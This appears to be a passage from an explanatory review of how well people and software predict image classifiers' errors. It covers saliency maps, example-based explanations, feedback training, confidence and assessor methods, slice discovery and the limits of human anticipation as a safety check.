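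This shows that models can reach the human–human ceiling, which Xu and colleagues' tests of older models could not show. But with only 80 pictures the scores are noisy, and among 45 models some will score above the ceiling partly by luck. Silhouettes are also among the five kinds of picture on which the 2021 study had already found convergence. The models ranked quite differently on Athreya and Malladi's other tests, such as picking the odd one out among coloured marks, so human-like errors on silhouettes are weak evidence about any other task. According to *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), the main type of error remaining in descriptions of whole scenes suggests that recent models sometimes rely on different parts of the picture from those people use.

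Scale seems to bring machine errors closer to human ones for some kinds of picture, but not reliably, and models of similar accuracy differ widely in how closely their errors match people's. The evidence for rotated objects is limited. The vision-only networks that Ollikka and colleagues tested were trained on up to 3.6 billion pictures but still failed on different pictures from people. Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to human accuracy, but it got only about two pictures wrong, which is too few to compare with people's errors.

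People who predict a network's failures from their own difficulty mostly miss failures when the network is less accurate than they are, and mostly raise false alarms when it is more accurate. If the accuracies in the worked example are reversed, the person fails on 30 pictures and the network on 10. If the person predicts a network failure on each of their own 30, at least 20 of those warnings will be false, and with a *κ* of 0.12, 25 will be.

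Developers could also train models directly on people's mistakes. In *HumanDec*, Hou (2026) trained four small vision-language models on people's answers to distorted photographs, including the wrong ones, and trained copies of the same models on the correct labels. On a new collection of pictures, when a person had chosen a wrong label, the models trained on people's answers chose the same label only 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often than the copies did. The copies predicted people's answers better overall in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven showed no clear difference.

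## Whether explanations and practice improve people's predictions

People fail to predict many of a classifier's errors because they expect it to classify images as they would. Explanations can weaken that expectation, but they often also lead people to predict errors that don't happen. Practice with feedback can teach people a rule about how a classifier works, at least when the rule is simple.

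### Expecting the machine to agree

Belief projection is the assumption that a machine decides as one would oneself. People who always projected, and who recognised every picture, would predict all of the machine's correct answers and none of its errors. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested 631 people for this pattern in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Each person saw 150 photographs and chose which of two labels ResNet-50 had given each one. The network had mislabelled two-thirds of them, so someone who always projected would score 33%.

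Seventy-six of these people saw the photographs without any explanation. They predicted 85.3% of the network's correct answers but only 32.5% of its errors, while guessing would give 50% for both. The 32.5% may overstate how well they anticipated errors, because people who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart will sometimes pick the network's wrong answer by accident.

Label familiarity provides better evidence of belief projection. Seven other people rated whether they could tell each pair of labels apart. The more familiar the labels, the better participants predicted the network's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors. Belief projection would produce this pattern, since people are surest of their own answer when they know the objects well. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers did not ask participants for their own answers and assumed these were usually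 correct.

### How saliency maps and examples work

A *saliency map* marks the pixels that most affected a classifier's answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' trials, the photograph showed a barn with a weathervane, and ResNet-50 had answered "flagpole". To make a map for that answer, a program generates 1,000 random masks, each of which hides some parts of the photograph. It runs every masked photograph through the network, records the score for "flagpole", and averages the masks, giving more weight to those with high scores. The value of the map at each pixel is

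map = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*m*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is how visible the pixel is under mask *i*, from 0 to 1, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score with that mask. Suppose there are only four masks, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. A pixel on the weathervane that is visible under the first two masks gets 1.5/1.6, or 0.94. A pixel on the barn wall that is visible under the second and third gets 0.7/1.6, or 0.44. Someone who sees the weathervane highlighted may guess that the network took it for a flagpole.

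*Explanation by example* shows a person training images that illustrate what the network has learned. Folke and colleagues showed four with each photograph, two for each possible label. A program chose them by drawing random sets of four and training a simplified copy of the network on each set. It kept the first set that led the copy to give the original network's answer with probability above 0.8. The copy stands in for the human learner, so the method works only if people learn from the same features of the images as the copy does.

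Other systems show examples that contributed directly to the answer. The simplest classifier in Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen's *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* finds the 20 training images most similar to a new picture and gives their most common label. It displays up to five of the images that have that label. However, participants judged an answer they could already see, so they were checking the classifier's answer rather than predicting it.

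### Catching errors on natural adversarial images

Folke and colleagues tested both aids on 160 people, with 40 in each of four groups. Everyone saw 89 photographs and chose between two labels for each. ResNet-50 had labelled 30 of them correctly and had mislabelled 29 ordinary photographs and 30 from ImageNet-A, the collection of natural adversarial examples. The paper reports its results as log-odds. Converted to percentages, they give these rates of correct prediction for a typical participant:

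| | Errors on ImageNet-A | Errors on ordinary photographs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 26 | 27 | 97 |
| Saliency maps | 49 | 44 | 95 |
| Examples | 35 | 32 | 88 |
| Both | 47 | 39 | 88 |

Maps and examples both helped people predict errors, and maps helped more. According to the paper's text, maps helped about four times as much as examples on ImageNet-A, but the ratio of its coefficients (1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples) is about two. People with both aids predicted 47% of the ImageNet-A errors, slightly fewer than people with maps alone and below the roughly 60% expected if the two benefits had added together.

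With maps or examples, people predict slightly less accurately on images the classifier labels correctly, and this matters more when the classifier is usually right. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 ordinary photographs out of 100 and people predict at the rates in the table. Without help, they would correctly predict about three of the 10 errors and give about two false warnings. With maps, they would predict about four errors and give about five false warnings. With examples, they would predict about three errors and give about ten false warnings.

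People can catch more errors just by predicting errors more often. The distance *d*, used earlier to estimate how well people tell trivial photographs from impossible ones, helps to separate this from real insight. Here it is

*d* = *z*(share of errors predicted) − *z*(share of correct answers mistaken for errors)

where *z* is the inverse of Φ. For ImageNet-A errors, *d* is 1.27 without help, 1.58 with maps and 0.82 with examples. So maps seem to have helped people tell errors from correct answers, while examples made them more suspicious and less discerning. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people who got both aids predicted 44.0% of errors and 78.9% of correct answers, which raises *d* only from 0.60 to 0.65. Nearly all of their gain on errors therefore came from predicting errors more often. These values are rough because they come from group averages, and those for Folke and colleagues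 depend heavily on small differences near 100%.

### Why a map changes someone's prediction

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare a map with the one they would have drawn themselves. They asked one group to outline the part of each photograph that mattered for the correct label, and another group to do the same for the alternative. If *s*<sub>1</sub> is the similarity between the network's map and people's outlines for the first label, and *s*<sub>2</sub> is the same for the second, then the theory gives

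odds with the map = odds without the map × exp(*λ*(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>))

where *λ* is a fitted number for how strongly maps sway people. Suppose someone thinks "barn" is four times as likely as "flagpole", so the odds of "flagpole" are 0.25. If the map has a similarity of 0.8 to the outlines for "flagpole" and 0.4 to those for "barn", and *λ* is 5, the odds rise to 0.25 × *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.85. The person now gives "flagpole" a 65% chance.

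Across 89 photographs, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's predictions. Part of that match comes from the starting odds, which the researchers measured in people who saw no maps, but adding the map comparison improved the fit. Maps raised the accuracy of people's predictions by 8 percentage points on average but lowered it on 33 of the photographs.

If both labels depend on the same part of the picture, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are equal and the map changes nothing. Maps could therefore be a poor aid for unusual poses. When a network labels a turned fire truck "school bus", the map may highlight the vehicle, which a person would also outline for "fire truck". None of these experiments tested turned objects.

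### When people already know the answer is wrong

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) reports experiments in which saliency maps made people worse at guessing a classifier's wrong label. The 150 online workers saw a photograph with its correct label, were told that a classifier had mislabelled it, and tried to pick the classifier's answer from five options. The other four options were chosen at random, so random guessing would score 20%. Some workers also saw five saliency maps made by three methods.

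People scored 81% without maps and 73% with them. In a stricter second experiment, both groups saw the same 200 photographs and nobody was in both groups. People scored 73% without maps and 63% with them.

Shen and Huang's result contradicts Folke and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Shen and Huang's workers knew that every answer was wrong, so maps couldn't help by making them trust the classifier less. Maps could only help them choose among wrong labels, which they already did well because random labels are easy to rule out.

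Maps clearly made people's predictions less accurate for two kinds of error. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% when the object looked like the wrong label, perhaps because the maps drew attention away from the overall resemblance. It also fell from 59% to 41% when the classifier had relied on the surroundings, for example by answering "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. This second drop is surprising because maps would be expected to help with such errors, but there were only 18 photographs of this kind, and seeing five maps at once may have confused people.

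Results in this research are typically mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments and interviews on saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. Of those 47, 55% reported some benefit from maps, 30% some harm and 70% some lack of effect, since one study could report all three. When people had to predict or judge the classifier's behaviour, maps helped mainly in cases where the classifier was wrong. People may still do badly on those cases even with maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people shown maps correctly predicted 60.7% of a network's answers overall but fewer than half of its errors.

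### Learning a rule from maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether studying maps helps people predict a network's answers later without maps. In each of three sessions, people studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some people saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test. Otherwise, a map could give away the answer without teaching people anything about the network. One group studied dummy maps, which marked eye-catching parts of the image and had no connection with the network.

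The study recruited 1,150 people for three tasks and compared six kinds of map. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last session for two of them, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad:

| | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 63 | 79 | 59 |
| Dummy maps | 61 | 80 | 49 |
| Grad-CAM | 84 | 82 | 54 |
| SmoothGrad | 78 | 86 | 61 |

The researchers had deliberately trained the husky network on biased photographs, so it relied on whether the background was snow or grass. Maps that highlighted the background let people discover this. Because the network was wrong on half of the images, becoming more suspicious would not have raised anyone's score, so people must have learned something about which images it got wrong. The leaf task was different because few people have opinions about leaf families that they could assume the network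 shares, and maps could highlight useful details such as the veins.

No kind of map reliably helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because maps show where the important pixels are but not what the network detects there. Knowing that a fox's ears matter doesn't help much if both kinds of fox have similar ears. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two categories looked more similar, though that comparison covers only three tasks. They also found that maps that scored well on a standard software test of faithfulness to the network were no more useful to people.

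### Similar images, feedback and teaching

Glasgow and colleagues gave people feedback after every prediction about their baseball classifier. In the last two of three rounds, one group also saw each picture with the four pictures most similar to it by the classifier's measure. That group scored 12.3, 13.9 and 14.3 out of 20 across the rounds. In the last round, people who weren't shown similar pictures scored 12.8, and always trusting the classifier would have scored 14.

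People predicted the classifier's choice better when more of the four similar pictures belonged to the category it chose. They may have followed the majority of the pictures without learning much about the classifier. The experiment did not check this by testing them later without the pictures. People who saw the similar pictures also became worse at judging for themselves whether a picture was about baseball. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.4% and then rose to 93.4%, while the other group's stayed at about 98%. An aid that makes people worse at recognising the object could also make them worse at noticing when the classifier is wrong.

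Feedback works much better when a single, clear signal predicts the errors. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a simulated AI's answers, along with its confidence in each, and asked whether each answer was right. Half of the answers were right. Over 50 trials with feedback, people's accuracy rose from 62% to 86% when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and from 55% to 87% when the AI was overconfident. People improved at recognising both right and wrong answers, so they hadn't just become more suspicious.

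When Li and Steyvers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant a probable error, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. A photograph has no single number like the confidence score, so people have to discover which of its many features matters. People in the study also saw the AI's answer first, so they were not predicting errors in advance.

Explanations may help people only when they also get feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI on many kinds of task, only 10 of which gave people feedback on outcomes. Explanations were associated with better joint performance when people also got feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't. But no study had varied feedback experimentally, so other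 differences between the studies could explain this.

Teaching people about failures directly also has mixed effects, at least for text. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people descriptions of a language model's strengths and weaknesses. Their predictions of the model's failures improved in ten subject areas and got worse in four. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios.

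### Telling a rule from general suspicion

Someone who has learned a rule and someone who merely expects more errors can catch equally many errors on a test made up mostly of errors. A better test includes pictures on which the rule predicts success. Suppose a network answers "wolf" for any animal on snow and "husky" for any animal on grass, and a test has equal numbers of both animals on both backgrounds:

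| | Errors predicted | Correct answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Always projects their own answer | 0% | 100% |
| Predicts errors on a random half | 50% | 50% |
| Knows the rule about snow | 100% | 100% |

The first two people both score 50% overall, so a researcher needs the separate columns to tell them apart. The study should also include a group that gets no explanation, only a warning about how often the network is wrong. If this group does as well as the people who saw maps, the maps helped no more than the warning did.

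Colin and colleagues' test images were new but of the same kind as those people had studied. To find out whether people can apply a rule to a different kind of input, researchers would have to test them on one without the aids. For unusual poses, they could teach people with pictures of vehicles and test them with pictures of furniture, using a network that copes with in-plane rotation but fails on many objects turned 90° in depth. People who had learned about pose would predict failure for a chair turned 90° in depth, and success for the same chair upright or rotated in-plane. People who had only become more suspicious of the network would predict failure for all three, and also for slightly blurred photographs that the network labels correctly.

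## Predicting failures automatically

Software can predict some of a classifier's errors without human judgement. Depending on the method, it can predict whether a particular image will cause an error, how many images in a large set will, which kinds of image cause errors, or which of two models will perform better on unfamiliar data.

### The classifier's own confidence

The standard method for single images uses the largest softmax probability as a confidence score. An operator picks a cut-off, say 0.8, accepts every answer that scores higher and sends the rest to a person. The score is available before anyone knows whether the answer is right, but this isn't quite failure prediction because the classifier has to process the image first.

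Researchers often measure how well such a score works by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image the classifier got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen image it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measured it on 77 sets of altered or unusual images. Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 for a vision transformer and 0.83 for EfficientNet-B4, so it is a useful warning. However, 75 of the 77 sets were photographs with artificial corruptions, and none isolated the effect of pose.

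Confidence can stay high on an unusual image because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Suppose an upright fire engine gets a raw score of 12 for "fire truck" and 8 for "school bus", and all other labels score far lower. The confidence in "fire truck" is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−4</sup>), or 0.98. If the turned fire engine scores 1 for "fire truck" and 5 for "school bus", the confidence in "school bus" is also 0.98, even though the highest raw score has dropped from 12 to 5.

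As a remedy, Shin and Kim tried using the highest raw score itself as the warning, but the AUROC fell to 0.80 for the vision transformer and 0.79 for EfficientNet-B4. Raw scores evidently vary for many reasons that have little to do with errors.

Training doesn't prevent confident errors on unusual images. The loss is computed only on the training images, so if none of them shows a fire engine from below, training doesn't penalize a confident mistake on that view. Alcorn and colleagues found many such errors on objects in random poses, and newer models make them too. *OODBench* (2026) reports that the vision-language models CLIP and BLIP2 confidently ruled out the correct category for an object in out-of-distribution images.

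Confidence also leaves out most of what the network has computed. The vision transformer that Shin and Kim tested represents each picture as 768 numbers before its final layer. For any one picture, confidence changes when these numbers shift slightly along one particular direction, but hardly changes when they shift slightly along any of the 767 directions at right angles to it.

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, uses some of this neglected information. If the network answers "school bus", CANARY compares the picture's numbers with those of training pictures that the network correctly labelled "school bus". It ignores the 512 directions in which training pictures vary most, because confidence already covers most of what they reveal, and measures the distance to the 100th-closest picture. The combined score is

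*S* = *w* ln *s*<sub>m</sub> + (1 − *w*) ln *s*<sub>r</sub>

where *s*<sub>m</sub> is the share of correctly labelled familiar pictures with no higher confidence, *s*<sub>r</sub> is the share that lie further from their neighbours, and *w* is a weight chosen on familiar pictures. With *w* = 0.8 and *s*<sub>m</sub> = 0.6, a picture at a typical distance (*s*<sub>r</sub> = 0.5) scores −0.55, while one that is further out than 99% of familiar pictures (*s*<sub>r</sub> = 0.01) scores −1.33. The lower score marks it as a likelier error.

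AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.854 to 0.855 for the vision transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4. Most methods that used distance without confidence did much worse, and one of them scored 0.49 on the vision transformer, which is no better than guessing. CANARY also can't catch an error when an unusual picture produces numbers typical of the wrong label. If a turned fire engine produces nearly the same numbers as an ordinary school bus, its confidence and distance will both suggest that the answer is right.

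### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Developers can also train a separate model to predict errors. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) ran a vision system on labelled images, recorded its accuracy on each, and trained a model called ALERT to predict that accuracy from general image features such as colour, texture and the directions of edges. ALERT can then predict whether the vision system will fail on a new image without running the system. On images from a robot's camera, it flagged those with strong shadows or bad exposure.

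Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a second model might spot errors that developers couldn't have removed simply by training the first one better. Knowing an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one when there are many possible answers, and the second model can use features the first one lacks.

Many vision systems produce a measure of their own confidence, and this often predicted failures better than ALERT did. Adding the two scores together worked better than using either alone. ALERT had a clearer advantage when Zhang and colleagues tested systems that detect attributes, such as whether a person is wearing sunglasses, on categories missing from those systems' training data. But ALERT had been trained on examples of such failures. The researchers say that ALERT is meant for familiar but difficult images, not unfamiliar ones. There is little reason to trust a model that predicts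 failures on images of overturned vehicles if its own training set contains none.

Researchers now often call such models *assessors*. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained one on all the softmax probabilities from a ResNet-50 classifier of cat and dog breeds. When the assessor flags an answer as wrong, another model predicts whether the classifier confused two breeds of the same species or confused a cat with a dog. If the prediction is a cat-dog confusion, the program switches to the highest-scoring breed of the other species.

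On 18,500 photographs from the web, the classifier made 4,280 errors. Of the answers the assessor flagged, 62% were wrong, and its reported scores imply that it caught about 28% of all errors. A rule that flagged every answer with below-average confidence caught about 76% of errors, but only 51% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The assessor's higher percentage doesn't show that it is a better predictor, because a stricter confidence cut-off would also have flagged fewer answers and probably been right more often.

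The whole procedure reduced cat–dog errors from 1,843 to 1,702. It worked better on skin lesions, where confusions between benign and malignant fell from 220 to 145. On prostate tissue, the assessor's flags correlated at only 0.09 with actual errors, so they were hardly better than guesses. One possible reason is that the assessors learned from the classifier's answers to its own training images, and classifiers usually make fewer errors on those than on new images.

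### Estimating the error rate on unlabelled images

An operator may have thousands of new images and no labels for them. *Average thresholded confidence*, proposed by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimates how many of them the classifier gets wrong:

1. Run the classifier on familiar, labelled images that it didn't train on, and measure its error rate.
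2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the same share of these images falls below it.
3. Run the classifier on the new images. The share that falls below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a classifier misreads 100 of 1,000 familiar images, an error rate of 10%. The confidence threshold is set so that exactly 100 of those images score below it. If that threshold is 0.62, and 700 of 2,000 new images score below it, the estimated error rate on the new images is 35%.

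Some images below the threshold may be classified correctly, and some above it may be misclassified. For example, 60 of the 100 errors on familiar images might fall below it, along with 40 correct answers, while the other 40 errors lie above it. The estimate is accurate as long as the new images also produce as many errors above the threshold as correct answers below it.

On new sets of images in ImageNet's categories, the error rates estimated by average thresholded confidence were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes an average confidence of 0.8 to mean 20% errors, was off by 6.0 points. In most of the other tests, average thresholded confidence was off by less than 6 points. It did worse when the new images showed subtypes missing from training, as when a classifier trained on some breeds of dog has to recognise others. Its estimates were then off by about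 7 to 18 points on average, although competing methods did worse.

Confident errors on unusual poses could make the prediction much less accurate. Suppose 1,000 new images consist of 700 ordinary ones, of which the classifier still gets 10% wrong, and 300 turned vehicles, all of which it misclassifies with confidence above the threshold. About 70 images fall below the threshold, so the method predicts a 7% error rate, when the true rate is 37%.

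Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every kind of shift. The same unlabelled images could have different correct labels, and therefore different error rates, unless something is known about how the new data differ from the old. It is enough to know that the change is a covariate shift, which leaves the correct labels unchanged, and that every kind of new picture also occurs among the familiar ones, even if rarely. In principle, the rare kinds can then be given more weight in the estimate. This doesn't help with a turned fire engine if the familiar data contain no vehicles in that pose.

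Errors are easier to predict under some context shifts. Garg and colleagues analysed a simplified classifier that relies partly on a reliable feature and partly on a misleading one, like the animal and the background in the cow and seal example. The method predicts the error rate correctly when the background becomes a worse guide to the animal, provided the animals are as easy to recognise as before. If the clearest views of the animals also disappear, the method underestimates the number of errors.

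### Finding the kinds of image that cause errors

A developer can't tell what to fix from an estimated error rate of 35%. *Slice discovery* looks for groups of similar images, or slices, on which a model does badly. *Towards Transparent Systems* (Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh, 2014) describes an early version that grouped misclassified faces and animals by attributes that people can name. It produced a "specification sheet" that people without training could follow, listing the conditions under which the system tends to fail.

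Newer programs don't need named attributes. They convert each labelled test image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers, and group the images by these numbers and the model's errors. A person then looks at each group and describes what its images have in common, such as "stop signs in snow".

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are correct. They trained a ResNet-18 network to detect everyday objects and showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images. Some groups came from two slice discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the others were random selections of the network's errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the network did badly.

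The researchers then looked for images that matched each description and found enough to check 136 descriptions. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on matching images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
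| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. The percentages may all be somewhat too high, because the comparison images were the ones CLIP scored as most typical of the object, and these may have been easier than average for the network.

The students' descriptions matched the images from Domino and PlaneSpot about equally well, but the descriptions for Domino were correct much more often. The number of images a description matched was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two programs.

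Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the programs look for groups of images with many errors. Suppose a network misses 20% of stop signs, both in snow and elsewhere. A program could still pick a group of 20 from 200 snowy photographs in which the network missed 15 signs. Anyone who looked at the group would blame the snow. Developers should therefore test a description on other matching images before they act on it.

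Students also drew different conclusions from the same images. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups from the two programs. For example, all three agreed that the network had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

### Searching with rendered and generated images

Slice discovery can find only the kinds of failure that occur in the test images. If those images include no overturned buses, it won't reveal that the classifier fails on them. A tester can make the missing images by rendering a 3D model in many settings, as Alcorn and colleagues did, and record which images the classifier gets wrong. No one has to label the images, because the tester already knows which object each one shows.

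The number of pictures needed depends on how rare the failures are. If a classifier fails on a share *f* of all possible settings, the probability that *n* random pictures include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a classifier fails on 1% of settings, testing 300 random pictures gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, but if it fails on only 0.01%, the same chance requires about 30,000 pictures. Searches that adjust the pose step by step towards a wrong label can find rare failures with fewer pictures. If the network's training views are known, Cooper and colleagues' orientation formula could help choose which orientations to test first.

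As with Alcorn and colleagues' random poses, the share of settings that cause failures isn't the error rate in use, which depends on how often each setting occurs. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 90% of overturned buses and 2% of upright ones. If one bus in 10,000 is overturned, the overall error rate is about 2.01%. At accident sites where half the buses are overturned, it is 46%.

Image generators can make test images without a 3D model, and Johnson and colleagues list methods that generate altered images among the alternatives to slice discovery. A tester could prompt an image generator for a bus on its side in a snowy street. Image generators cover many more objects and scenes than a small library of 3D models, but they may draw the bus badly or leave it upright, so someone would have to check the pictures before counting the classifier's answers as errors.

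### Comparing models before unusual data exist

A developer choosing between two models may have no unusual images to test them on. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (ICLR 2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues looked for measurements on ordinary images that predict how well a model will do on new data. They used the numbers a network produces just before its final layer. These numbers place each image at a point in a space with many dimensions, so images of dogs form one cloud of points and images of cats form another.

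The most useful measurements included the clouds' *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads out. A similar but simpler measure is the participation ratio, (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*², where each *λ* is the cloud's variance in one direction. A cloud with variances of 5, 5 and 0 has a ratio of 2, and one with variances of 9.9, 0.1 and 0 has a ratio of about 1. The effective dimension gives more weight to the points that matter most for telling the categories apart. Another useful measurement, utility, runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 0 as the clouds shrink to single points.

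Both appear in a formula for how easy the clouds are to separate:

*N* = *PD* / (*Ψ*(1 + *R*<sup>−2</sup>))

Here *P* is the number of clouds, *D* is their effective dimension, *Ψ* is their utility and *R* is the spread of each cloud relative to the position of its centre. *N* is the number of dimensions needed to separate the clouds at least half the time after a random projection, so a low *N* means the clouds are easy to separate. With *P* = 2, *Ψ* = 0.9 and *R* = 1, *N* is 11.1 when *D* is 10 and 6.7 when *D* is 6. A low effective dimension therefore makes the familiar categories easier to tell apart. But Chou and colleagues found that it also predicts worse performance on new categories, perhaps because the network has kept too few features that would help with them.

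In their first experiments, Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many settings. They then replaced each network's final layer with one trained on categories the network had never seen, and measured accuracy on those categories. In their conference poster, they report that the correlation between effective dimension and this accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across five network designs. Ordinary test accuracy was a weaker and less consistent predictor of accuracy on the new categories.

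They also applied the measurements to 20 published network designs, each with an older version and a newer one that is more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 designs, the measurements clearly favoured one version, and they compared the two versions on nine other image collections. Forecasts based on the measurements were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

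Always choosing the older version would have been nearly as accurate as using the measurements, with 85 of the 126 comparisons correct (67%). The measurements pointed to the older version for 13 of the 14 designs, so the entire difference comes from the other design, WideResNet, for which they correctly pointed to the newer version. This part of the study is therefore weaker evidence for the measurements than the gap between 73% and 37% suggests.

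These results also don't apply directly to unusual poses, because the new data showed different categories and the researchers trained a new final layer for them. A turned fire engine still belongs to a category the network already has. When Chou and colleagues tested networks on corrupted pictures from the original categories, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. But turning an object differs from corrupting a picture, so neither result shows which measurement would work best for poses.

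### Software and people on the same images

No published study appears to have compared people with any of these methods on pictures of objects in unusual poses. The closest comparison is by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who used ordinary photographs and a program that answers questions about them. In a later part of their study, people predicted whether the program would succeed on 50 test images, some of them after practising with feedback on 50 others. The researchers also tried three automatic methods:

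| Method of prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always predicting success | 58% |
| Cut-off on the program's confidence | 60% |
| People without feedback | 63% |
| ALERT-style model, using the image and question | 65% |
| People after practice with feedback | 76% |
| Second model, using the program's 1,000 answer scores | 81% |

People who had practised did better than two of the three automatic methods, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues decline to rank people against software. The two second models had trained on about 81,000 examples, while people had seen only 50. Each group also had only 14 people.

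The practised group may have just learned how often the program answered their question correctly. Each person saw the same question, such as "How many people are there?", with every image. If the program answers a question correctly only 25% of the time, someone who notices this can score 75% by always predicting failure, without looking at the pictures. Seeing the program's confidence in its top five answers didn't improve people's predictions beyond what feedback alone achieved.

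The earlier estimate from Meding and colleagues' experiment was that people shown two random photographs, one that a network classified correctly and one that it got wrong, could tell which was which about 67% of the time. On ImageNet's ordinary photographs, comparing the confidence of Shin and Kim's vision transformer on each photograph would identify the wrong one about 88% of the time (an AUROC of 0.88). Confidence probably does better than people on ordinary photographs, although the figures come from separate studies of different networks and the estimate for people is rough.

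The ranking could be different for unusual poses, because confident errors make the network's confidence less useful for predicting failures, while a person can see at once that a fire engine is upside down. Researchers could test this by comparing the AUROC of people's forecasts with that of the network's confidence on Abbas and Deny's rotated objects.

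## Human anticipation as a safety check

An operator could try to make a classifier safer by asking people where it will fail, then fixing or avoiding those cases. For this to work as a safety check, five things have to be true:

1. People can list the ways in which inputs will vary.
2. They can judge which of those variations will make the model fail.
3. They catch the rare and costly failures.
4. Their judgement stays valid when the model changes.
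5. Someone acts on what they say.

### Listing how inputs will vary

People know a lot about the world that a training set leaves out. For example, they know that buses can overturn, even if they have never seen a photograph of it. The NYU Center for Data Science makes the general claim that humans are "much more competent" than machine learning systems at identifying gaps in a data set.

People can still fail to anticipate obvious cases. In March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a pedestrian crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) quotes its finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The car's radar had detected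 the pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before the impact.

Almost anyone asked how people cross roads would have mentioned jaywalking, so this case could be a reason to ask more people, including some outside the design team. That should help with ordinary variations, but combinations are harder to cover. Ten factors with five settings each, such as pose, lighting and background, give almost 10 million combinations. Testers can test the 50 single settings and the 1,125 pairs, and can sometimes estimate the rest, as with Abbas and Deny's rule for objects both turned and resized.

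No list can stay complete for long, though. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that developers can't cover every situation a general system will meet, partly because the world changes and creates situations that weren't possible when the system was trained.

### Judging which variations cause failures

The evidence on this premise is mixed. People anticipated classifiers' errors on Nartker and colleagues' striking photographs, but did so poorly on Mueller and colleagues' transformed pictures of tools. People and machines also often fail on different images.

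This may not matter much when testing is easy. Once someone has listed "vehicles on their sides", developers can run the classifier on rendered images of them instead of guessing the result. Human judgement matters more when there are too many candidate inputs to test, and people may judge better if they can try some inputs and see the results.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), paid people to hunt for errors in this way, but with classifiers of web pages rather than images. One classifier detected hate speech and the other adult content, to help advertisers avoid both. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, submitted the addresses of pages they thought a classifier had mislabeled, and trusted judges checked them. Workers earned a cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for an error. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence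 in its wrong answer, so workers earned the most for pages such as hate speech labeled harmless with high confidence.

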